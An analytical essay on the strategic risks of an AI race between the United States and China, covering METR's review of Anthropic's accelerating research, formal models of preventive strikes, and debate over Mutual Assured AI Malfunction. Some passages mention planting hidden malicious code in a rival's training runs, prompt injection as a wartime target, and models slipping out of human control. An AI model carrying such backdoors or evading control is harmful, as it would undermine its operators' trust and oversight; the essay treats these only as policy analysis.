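Progress at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has recently proved hard to measure. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). The company had become less confident in that judgment because its tests no longer captured further improvement.

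METR then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

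A foreign agency that counted chips and buildings would probably have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Testing the company's public models would not have helped much either, because their results alone are compatible with one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The faster trend became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The evidence for an earlier speed-up was also ambiguous. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three measures showed faster progress and a fourth did not.

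A spy inside the company could do better, but METR had help that few spies get, because Anthropic's researchers collected data for it and explained the data. Even so, METR would not have been surprised if the true pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. A capability that was three years away at the old pace would arrive in about 28 months at the bottom of that range and in 12 months at the top. METR also changed its mind several times about what might slow progress.

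Partial information about a rival's AI program could be worse than none. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A foreign agency that stole the poll results and little else might take them much more seriously than METR did.

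The episode also partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, because anyone in Beijing could read METR's main finding in a newspaper. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect breakthroughs to stay fairly public as long as private companies lead the field. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a suspicious government would have to trust METR's judgment.

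### Why better intelligence might not prevent a strike

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is within months of a decisive breakthrough. Suppose also that an intelligence agency detects 80 percent of real cases and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Its alarms would be right only about 30 percent of the time, so a government that attacks only when it puts the chance of a real case above 40 percent would not attack after an alarm.

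If the agency halves its rate of false alarms, an alarm is right about 46 percent of the time. That is enough for the government to attack, and more than half of its attacks are mistakes. Perfect intelligence would prevent the mistakes but not the other attacks. For this government, fairly good intelligence is more dangerous than either poor or perfect intelligence.

A more frightened government might attack at 20 percent. It would act even on the poorer intelligence, and about 70 percent of its attacks would be mistakes. Poor visibility therefore protects a rival from a calm government but puts it at greater risk from a frightened one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they see this as a danger of any race to superintelligence, not only of their own proposal, MAIM.

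Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This seems less likely for data centers than for nuclear forces. Bombing a rival's data centers does little to protect a state's own data centers, because the rival still has its missiles. To protect them, the state would also have to attack the rival's missiles and bases, which would risk a much larger war.

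### No test to wait for

An expected bomb test can force a leader to decide whether to strike, as China's did for President Johnson in September 1964. AI has no obvious equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest treating fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds its own successors without human researchers, as the line a state must not cross.

AI can speed up a company's research substantially before it can do that research on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI had sped up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A rival that waited for full autonomy before striking would have had no reason to act while the pace of progress doubled. It would also need inside information to know when the research no longer depended on humans.

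Delaney suggests that a state could expand its compute so gradually that no single step provoked an attack. But a vague threat can still deter. NATO countries have no precise rule for when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, and Delaney thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew they never would.

The lack of a threshold probably makes a strike slightly less likely, because leaders can nearly always find a reason to wait another month. It could also keep a strike under consideration for longer. After a bomb test, a rival knows it would be attacking a nuclear power, but a government that feared superintelligence might never be sure whether it still had time to act.

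### Theft, civilian users and private owners

An AI company can keep copies of a model out of an attacker's reach, whereas Iran could move its uranium into tunnels but could not duplicate it. Because models can be copied, a trailing state can also steal one instead of attacking. Delaney thinks theft might keep China close behind the United States even during an intelligence explosion, although China would have fewer chips to run what it stole.

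Better security at American labs could therefore raise the risk of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer such a war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. This risk is not yet pressing. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites a finding by RAND experts that leading companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers.

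Civilian use of AI infrastructure makes a missile strike on it less attractive. Delaney notes that this infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that an attack might look more escalatory than the attacker intended. Governments have become used to cyberattacks on each other's companies, but not to missile strikes on them.

But civilian use also makes a peaceful settlement harder. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons. Few governments would let inspectors see an AI system's algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces used it, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors might have to see these things to know what the system was for.

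Anthropic had a similar problem with METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The best evidence of how far along the company was would also help a rival catch up. An AI agreement like the 2015 deal that held back Iran's nuclear program would therefore be harder to verify.

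Private ownership adds to the difficulty. Kreps observes that companies' timelines and incentives can differ from their government's, so a promise of restraint from Washington would depend partly on firms it does not fully control. Mueller points out that companies also have strong reasons to advertise how powerful AGI will be, since this attracts investors. The same advertising may make Chinese leaders more afraid of losing.

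### How speed changes the decision

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program for at least 20 months before President Johnson decided against it. Estimates of AI progress can go out of date much sooner. According to thezvi, within about six weeks Anthropic raised its published estimate of its speed-up from at least 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold, and METR's estimate was 1.9-fold.

Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion could be too fast or too slow to provoke an attack. If it lasted only days, China might not notice it in time. If it took many years, China could probably keep up and would have less to fear. An explosion lasting months to a few years is more dangerous because China would have time to notice it but possibly not to catch up. Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to reach major milestones close together, leaving neither with a decisive lead. They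 may be right about ordinary progress, but probably not about an intelligence explosion.

### When a worse disaster does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first posted in December 2025) argues that a greater risk of disaster makes governments more careful when the danger is nuclear war, but not when they are racing to deploy AGI.

In the nuclear case, a state considers a first strike that costs I to launch. It has a probability π of disarming the enemy, which would bring a prize worth V. If it fails, the state suffers a disaster that costs D. If the state waits, peace continues, which Tan counts as 0. The strike is worthwhile if

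V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

A worse disaster makes a first strike less attractive. If I = 1 and π = 0.5, the prize has to be worth more than 12 when D is 10, and more than 102 when D is 100.

In the AGI race, I is the cost of deploying the system and π is the probability that it does what its developers want. If it does not, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If it works, the state that deployed it gets most of the prize and the other gets a share, S. The two payoffs are

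Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term containing D is the same in both, so it cancels out. Deploying first is better if

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

With the same numbers and a winner who takes everything (S = 0), states deploy whenever the prize is worth more than 2, however large D is. If V is 3 and D is 100, deploying first is worth −49.5, which is still better than the −50 from coming second. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", which here runs from 2 to 102. Sharing the prize would make states more patient. If the loser kept 40 percent, the threshold for deploying would rise from 2 to 10.

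This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk of catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leads to a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, states choose whether to race at all, and restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that Tan's own model describes a race already under way.

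Even a small chance of restraint makes a large difference. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys if the state waits, and keep S at 0. The threshold becomes

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π.

This gives Tan's nuclear condition when r = 0 and the AGI condition when r = 1. If r is 0.9 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 12 instead of 2, because the size of the disaster matters whenever waiting might prevent it.

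Tan's AGI condition is about deploying a system, not about attacking a rival. A trailing state may have nothing to deploy, so it must choose between waiting and attacking. The cost of war deters it much as in the nuclear case, because waiting avoids that cost. But it may suffer an AI catastrophe if it waits, so a larger D gives it more reason to attack.

For example, suppose the rival will certainly deploy AGI unless someone stops it. If it does deploy, there is a 50 percent chance that the AGI works and the trailing state loses 20 by being dominated, and a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which the trailing state loses D. A strike cuts the chance of deployment by 20 percentage points, but the trailing state loses 10 by striking. The strike is worthwhile if D is above 80. If the state would lose 20 by striking, D would have to be above 180.

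Tan argues that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would mainly change what leaders believe about D. The same disaster could make leaders who were considering an attack more willing to carry it out. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while AGI is far off, but near the end of the race, a trailing state that sees its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system or attack.

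### Which nuclear lessons apply

Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attacks is a poor guide to a strike on American or Chinese compute, because none of the target countries in their data had nuclear weapons.

The American decision not to attack China in 1964 is more relevant, because a government considering a strike on AI compute would also have to judge whether it could tolerate its rival's success. It would have less evidence, since by 1964 American officials had almost two decades of experience with nuclear weapons, while nobody has any experience with superintelligence.

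The loss of inspections in Iran after June 2025 may be an even better guide. Much of what outsiders know about AI comes from what companies choose to publish, and a government whose data centers had been bombed could immediately stop them from publishing. The attacker would then have even less information than before the strike to judge how fast its rival was recovering.

The closest precedent for the decision whether to strike is the Soviet threat to China's nuclear program in 1969, because China already had nuclear weapons. But its arsenal then was tiny compared with what either China or the United States has now.

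## Whether the threat of sabotage can hold back an AI race

In 1969 the Soviet Union got China to negotiate by threatening to attack its nuclear program, without ever doing so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that threats against AI projects could restrain states in a similar way. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to let a rival dominate the rest. Knowing this, no state would expect to gain from starting such a project. But the threat works only if the rival believes the attacker would accept the consequences, and the argument that the expected harm from war deters preventive strikes implies that the attacker would not.

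### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose

The case for MAIM has four premises:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could endanger them all.
2. Rivals would therefore see an attempt to build it alone as a threat to their survival, whatever promises came with it.
3. They are able to disable such a project, because it depends on huge data centers, poorly guarded secrets and fragile supply chains.
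4. Protecting the project would take so much time and money that it would become less competitive.

Conclusion: a state that tries to build superintelligence alone should expect a rival to stop it first.

On the second premise, Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes what such governments fear as "trampling," in which the winner uses its advantage to threaten their country's survival. Even the builder's allies would worry that it could lose control of the superintelligence.

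The proposed escalation ladder starts with espionage and moves through covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks, and kinetic attacks on data centers to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and colleagues consider kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" and do not advocate attacks.

They also suggest ways to make the standoff safer. Governments would tell each other which activities they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build large data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. They would also accept inspections and avoid fortifying their data centers in ways that a rival might find threatening. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want American labs to adopt the strictest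 level of cybersecurity, because a frightened rival that could still hack into the labs would have less need to use missiles.

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, although Wildeford and Delaney say in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear which. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default, meaning that states can already spy on and cripple each other's AI projects, and they want governments to preserve that ability.

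AI compute is vulnerable to sabotage, but there is little sign so far that this restrains anyone. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asks why we do not already see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that the United States is leading China and "will continue to do so". It would be odd to announce this if pulling ahead invited an attack. The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of defeat approaching.

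A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argues that states have less reason to attack while the gap between them stays small. On this view, the threat of sabotage would hold states back only when one was about to pull far ahead. That may be right, but nobody can test the prediction until then, when the danger is greatest.

### Stopping a project instead of avenging an attack

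Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking first. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after MAD, but the threat is to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival gains dominance, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A project that could lead to dominance |
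| When the threatening state acts | After the enemy attacks | Before the project succeeds |
| What acting achieves | Devastates the enemy, but does not undo the attack | Stops or delays the project |
| What the state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Spies, hackers or missiles that can reach the project |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

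In Tan's model, a threat to retaliate later would be useless because a state that has built a working AGI dominates its rivals in every domain, so they no longer have a credible second strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call this pre-emption, although it was preventive. They were writing in September 2025, before the second and much longer war with Iran, and the comparison now suggests that a state may find it hard to disable a rival's program and stop there.

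Threatening to act before the harm occurs, rather than after, is more believable in one respect. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would not bring back the victim's cities, so its leaders might decide not to, whereas sabotaging a dangerous project would benefit the attacker immediately. But MAD requires much less judgment from leaders, because they can keep the peace by doing nothing until someone launches a nuclear weapon. Under MAIM, they have to decide from incomplete intelligence that a rival's research has become intolerable, and then strike first. Mazarr argues that this "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

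Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made MAD reliable, including a clear trigger, certainty about who attacked, forces that survive a first strike, and a shared understanding of the rules. They find all seven missing or doubtful for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM as if it were a threat of retaliation. They argue that a state can stop a project without waiting to be attacked, and that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They are right on both points. But any threat depends on the other side understanding it and expecting it to succeed, and both conditions remain doubtful for MAIM.

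### A threat that works only if costs do not deter

The costs of a strike deter a state only if d × L is smaller than C, but MAIM works only if the rival believes d × L is larger than C. These conditions cannot both be true of the same attack. If costs deter strikes, the race continues, and if they do not, racing may lead to war.

The best outcome for MAIM would be a threat so believable that nobody ever has to carry it out. A simple calculation shows how believable that is. Suppose a leading state would gain V by completing its project and lose K if a rival attacked, and that an attack would certainly stop the project. Holding back is worth 0. If the state puts the chance of an attack at q, racing is worth

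(1 − q)V − qK,

so it holds back only if q is above V / (V + K). With V = 10 and K = 5, q has to be above 67 percent.

If the leading state knows that racing carries a 10 percent chance of attack, it races and accepts that risk. If the rival makes its threat more credible and the chance rises to 50 percent, the leading state still races, and an attack is five times as likely. It holds back only if the chance is above 67 percent, and the rival then has no reason to attack. A fairly credible threat is therefore more dangerous than one that nobody believes. Governments trying to establish MAIM might have to pass through this dangerous range, since they are unlikely to become fully convinced of each other's resolve all at once.

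MAIM's first premise, that superintelligence brings dominance, makes deterrence harder. If it is true, a rival would risk more to stop superintelligence, but the leading state would also risk more to get it. If V is 100 instead of 10, q has to be above 95 percent.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, starting with a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks. If that happens, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM is correct as a prediction.

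The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that a situation that could end peacefully could easily become very dangerous.

Other writers want to deter attacks on AI projects rather than the projects themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would also weaken MAIM, because a state whose data centers could survive an attack would have less to fear from one. MAIM favors remote data centers, whereas one option Mueller describes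 for deterring an attack is to put them near civilians.

A government might well want to protect its own projects while threatening its rival's. If both governments protected their projects successfully, neither threat would deter much.

### Whether cheap sabotage is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid the dilemma by relying on the lower steps of the escalation ladder, such as spying and hacking, which states already do to each other without going to war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that military cyber units need little justification to prepare attacks on AI data centers, because preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is part of their job. The saboteur would lose little by carrying out such attacks, so the rival has good reason to believe the threat.

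The leading state may believe the threat of sabotage and race anyway. Suppose sabotage is certain, reduces the leading state's payoff by 1 unit, and has a one-in-five chance of stopping the project. If completing the project is worth V = 10 units, racing is still worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 units.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would halt AI development. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier saved version if someone damages it. A destructive worm would have to spread through different kinds of hardware run by different organizations, and operators could interrupt it by turning off the power. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, but both sides slowed down and kept going. Abecassis had not seen even kinetic strikes halt AI development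 in an exercise, but accepts that the sample is small. Games also reflect what their designers and players already believe.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gets a similar result from a formal model. In a single round, the United States and China sabotage each other, even though cooperation would produce the most growth. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

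Mutual sabotage would still give both countries more time. If it slowed their AI work by a fifth, four years of work would take five. The extra year could be valuable if they used it to make AI safer or to protect their nuclear forces. But it would do little for a state that feared losing, because its rival's six-month lead would grow to seven and a half months.

Covert sabotage might achieve more by making a rival distrust its models than by delaying them. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use its models for sensitive military work, and it could not dominate other countries without doing so. This seems the most promising form of covert sabotage, since a bluff takes almost no effort and the model's owner may struggle to disprove it. How well it would work depends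 on how thoroughly American engineers could check their models, and they would have a strong incentive to get better at this.

Cyberattacks can be risky too. A state that repeatedly sabotages its rival will probably be found out, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals, and the fact that no rival has taken down the American power grid, as evidence that vague threats can deter. But if fear of retaliation protects the grid, it could also protect the data centers that depend on the grid.

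If sabotage failed, the attacker would have to escalate or accept defeat. For China, the next step could be a very large one. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to strike the United States with long-range missiles that Americans would know were non-nuclear.

### Red lines and inspections

A state can hold back only if it knows roughly what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines, including their own at fully autonomous AI research, need not be precise. Laws often require people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word, and people still adjust their behavior. But courts settle what "reasonable" means in disputed cases, and no court could do this for the United States and China.

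Abecassis thinks autonomous research is about the latest point at which anyone could react, because the AI agents that write ordinary software might soon afterwards produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Drawing an earlier line based on particular skills would be hard. New models tend to improve at many things at once, developers cannot reliably predict by how much, and models can become more capable after their initial training.

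Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that MAIM's way of obtaining them is circular. A state would demand inspections under threat of sabotage, yet it would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look much more like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with vague red lines and clarify them through talks. If talks fail, early acts of sabotage can show the rival that it has gone too far. But sabotage is hard to use as a warning while keeping it secret. If a company mistakes it for an accident, its government will learn nothing about what the saboteur cannot tolerate. The saboteur therefore has to give up some deniability, which raises the risk of retaliation.

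Abecassis prefers red lines that outsiders can see more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centers. These limits would make the threat clearer, but states would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Self-defense or coercion

Rehman and colleagues object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They think the threat is self-defense and the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance. They expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and observe that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney point out that, for now, most people regard training AI as legitimate and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable.

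The self-defense argument is convincing if a project is a bid for dominance. But the rival would be the one judging its purpose, and companies use much the same chips and methods to serve ordinary customers. Two governments could each believe that its own program was defensive and the other's was not.

Rehman and colleagues also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself and respond that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce it. They have a point, since leaders could panic even without MAIM. But under an official policy of attacking, leaders facing unclear intelligence would have plans ready and perhaps a reputation to protect. Even if both sides kept to the rules, a 3 percent chance of a mistaken attack each year would mean a 26 percent chance of at least one over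 ten years.

Mazarr, who wrote the earlier critique with Rehman and Mueller, also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack, so the rival would have to act early, when its evidence was weakest. In the later essay, he argues that there will probably never be a single moment when a state reaches superintelligence, because it will emerge unevenly and through many small steps. If so, threats of sabotage are mostly unnecessary. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is consistent with either a long, gradual acceleration or the beginning of an intelligence explosion, so it does not settle whether he is right.

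### Whether a delay can sustain a stalemate

Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its AI program, because if it refuses, it risks essentially the same loss. In the formula, K is then zero, and the state races unless an attack is certain.

Abecassis thinks the problem is worse because sabotage probably only delays a project. A government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent security, or feared that its rival would get there first, might accept a long delay and keep trying. To stop such a government, the rival would have to threaten targets other than AI, which would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment and make a wider war more likely. One reason for hope, according to Abecassis, is that leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might put them off even if the expected gain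 were positive.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state determined to build it would have to spend heavily to protect its data centers, leaving less for research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push the state toward safer ones. If it refused inspections and kept going after several warnings, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to last only for some years, until states can verify an agreement.

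By a rough estimate, a kinetic attack would cause a delay of one to five years, which could be long enough to reach an agreement. In 1994, the United States and North Korea signed a deal four months after Kim Il Sung's offer, but nobody had bombed the North's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites. The threat of an attack may therefore help negotiations more than an attack would.

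The threat would also work better if the state making it accepted limits on its own AI. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead itself, but might accept a slowdown that bound both countries. In the formula, V is what a state gains by racing instead of holding back. If holding back no longer meant losing to a rival, V might fall from 10 to 2, and a 29 percent chance of an attack would be enough to deter the state from racing. V could rise again if one side thought it could cheat in secret, because a rival that had slowed down would be easier to beat.

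In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage distinguishes between a strike made when no rules exist and a threat to enforce specific safety and security standards that a state has broken. Brundage would start with milder penalties, such as cutting off advanced chips or imposing tariffs, and reserve military threats by a coalition for extreme cases. A government that lost access to chips for breaking a published limit would at least know how to get them back.

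## Who would strike whom, and what would make waiting safer

Most of the argument about MAIM concerns a trailing state that attacks to stop its rival from dominating it. But a state that already had AGI might also attack to keep others from getting it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one, though they consider the overall probability of war low.

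### Why the leader might strike

Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress continues, without trying to judge how close AGI is. They set out the variables that would create pressure for a preventive war and apply them to three scenarios for how that pressure could lead to one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both main findings. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Burdette at the low end of published views on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks at the high end.

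The condition d × L > C suggests why the leader could be the more dangerous of the two. Its position differs from the trailing state's in almost every respect:

| | Trailing state | Leading state with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What it could lose (L) | Possibly its independence | Its monopoly |
| What an attack would achieve (d) | Delay to a large program that may recover quickly | Delay to a smaller program that may recover slowly |
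| What the victim could retaliate with (C) | Nuclear weapons and perhaps AGI | Nuclear weapons, but no AGI |
| What it knows about AGI | Mostly what it can learn from outside | What its own systems can do |
| Other options | Copying, theft, stronger nuclear forces | Export controls, tighter security |

Suppose a trailing state puts L at 100, expects an attack to cut its chance of losing by 15 percentage points, and expects retaliation to cost it 20. The expected gain of 15 is less than the cost, so it does not attack. The leader puts L at only 40, because losing its monopoly would leave it equal to its rival rather than at the rival's mercy. But it expects an attack to cut its chance of that loss by 30 points, and it believes its AI would limit the cost of retaliation to 5. The expected gain of 12 exceeds that cost, so it attacks.

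The leader attacks in this example mainly because it expects so little retaliation. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, the leader would also face a cost of about 20, and neither state would attack. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and never came close to attacking the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, though it had no quick way to win.

A monopolist might also have little reason to bomb its rival. If AGI gave the monopolist overwhelming power, it could probably stop the rival's program with an ultimatum. If AGI gave it only a small advantage, keeping the monopoly would not be worth a war. An attack makes most sense in between, when the monopolist has a valuable advantage that it expects to lose.

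The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and China would find it harder to replace compute lost in a strike. By this reasoning, the United States would be the more likely attacker, and the most dangerous period would be after it had AGI and before China did. MAIM's supporters usually describe nearly the reverse.

### Why a trailing state might copy or steal

A state that is behind can try to catch up without fighting. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, puts the American lead in advanced models at two to three months, down from more than a year. It also says that competitors keep replicating each other's advances. If that continued until AGI was built, the first state to build it would not have a monopoly for long.

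Theft can shorten the gap further. American officials usually worry about Chinese spies, but Stokes, in the CNAS report, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. He thinks China's own alleged thefts would justify this. He admits that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies organized themselves to steal technological secrets.

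The option of theft makes a strike much harder to justify. Suppose a trailing state has a 60 percent chance of losing the race if it does nothing. Theft would cut this to 40 percent and cost 1 unit, while a strike would cut it to 30 percent and cost 20. The strike is better than doing nothing if L is above about 67, but better than theft only if L is above 190.

The leader has no equivalent option, because it cannot keep a monopoly by stealing from a rival that is behind. It has to slow the rival down or protect its own secrets. This may partly explain Burdette and Demelash's finding, but the finding could fail if the leader's security became good enough to stop theft, or if progress became so fast that a stolen model was out of date within weeks. The trailing state would then again have to choose between attacking and waiting.

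Before it reached that point, a trailing state could also try to slow the leader more quietly. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a security report predicting that China will delay shipments of generators, transformers and other components that American data centers need, especially if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. The delays would look much like ordinary shortages. The report also describes an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The published version omits the details, so outsiders cannot check that estimate, but slow deliveries alone would let China gain time at very little risk.

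### What the two governments seem to believe

Nearly all of this depends on what leaders believe about AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the RAND study as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that advisers who tell leaders how much AI could change the balance of power might help them prepare, but might also persuade them that they must not lose.

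It would be better to give leaders the arguments on both sides than to keep them ignorant, because they would probably find out anyway, in a crisis and with little time to think. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if it does not survive, the danger is grave whoever wins. A leader who accepted this would have less reason to treat winning as all that matters.

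Washington has often described AI as a race to be won. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Cipher Brief describes the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan as a wartime approach that assumes a decisive contest. But American officials also assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, according to Mazarr, so they have had little reason to consider attacking anyone.

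Chinese policy is harder to summarize. The CNAS report considers four interpretations of it and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and it might never. A government that cares more about using AI in factories and services would presumably see less reason to fight over who builds AGI first.

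Chinese views may be changing. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival and that advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, no Chinese outlet as authoritative had used such strong language about the threat before.

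Fear of losing control of AI could make a strike either more or less likely. It gives a government a reason to cooperate with the United States, which would suffer from the same disaster. But if cooperation failed, the same fear could become a reason to attack, because waiting would no longer look safe. The essay is limited evidence of what China's leaders would do, even though it appeared in a party journal.

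The two governments had started talking months before the essay appeared. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. They planned to meet again in late September, during what *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) called "a frenzy of headlines about AI safety". Stokes said beforehand that at best he expected both sides to find the talks constructive.

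Exercises provide another kind of evidence about how officials might reason. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, one scenario in RAND's Day After AGI series. Each exercise in the series presents players with a national security or economic crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone acting as national security adviser leads the discussion, which RAND models on a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who recommend a response to the president. Because the players decide only what the United States should do, the exercises provide little evidence about how Chinese leaders would see the same crisis.

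In *Red Kraken*, a game that CSIS ran with members of Congress in July 2026, China tries to delay American forces while it moves against Taiwan. Each side divides a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five are traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involve AI, such as the manipulation of sensors or prompt injection, which means slipping hidden instructions into the material that an AI system reads. The game is not about a race to AGI, but a war over Taiwan might be the most likely occasion for an attack on AI compute, because both countries would already be facing most of the consequences that deter such an attack in peacetime.

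### What Stokes proposed

Stokes's call to plan for strikes on Chinese data centers got far more attention than any of these exercises. Press accounts mix what he wrote in August with what he said in September.

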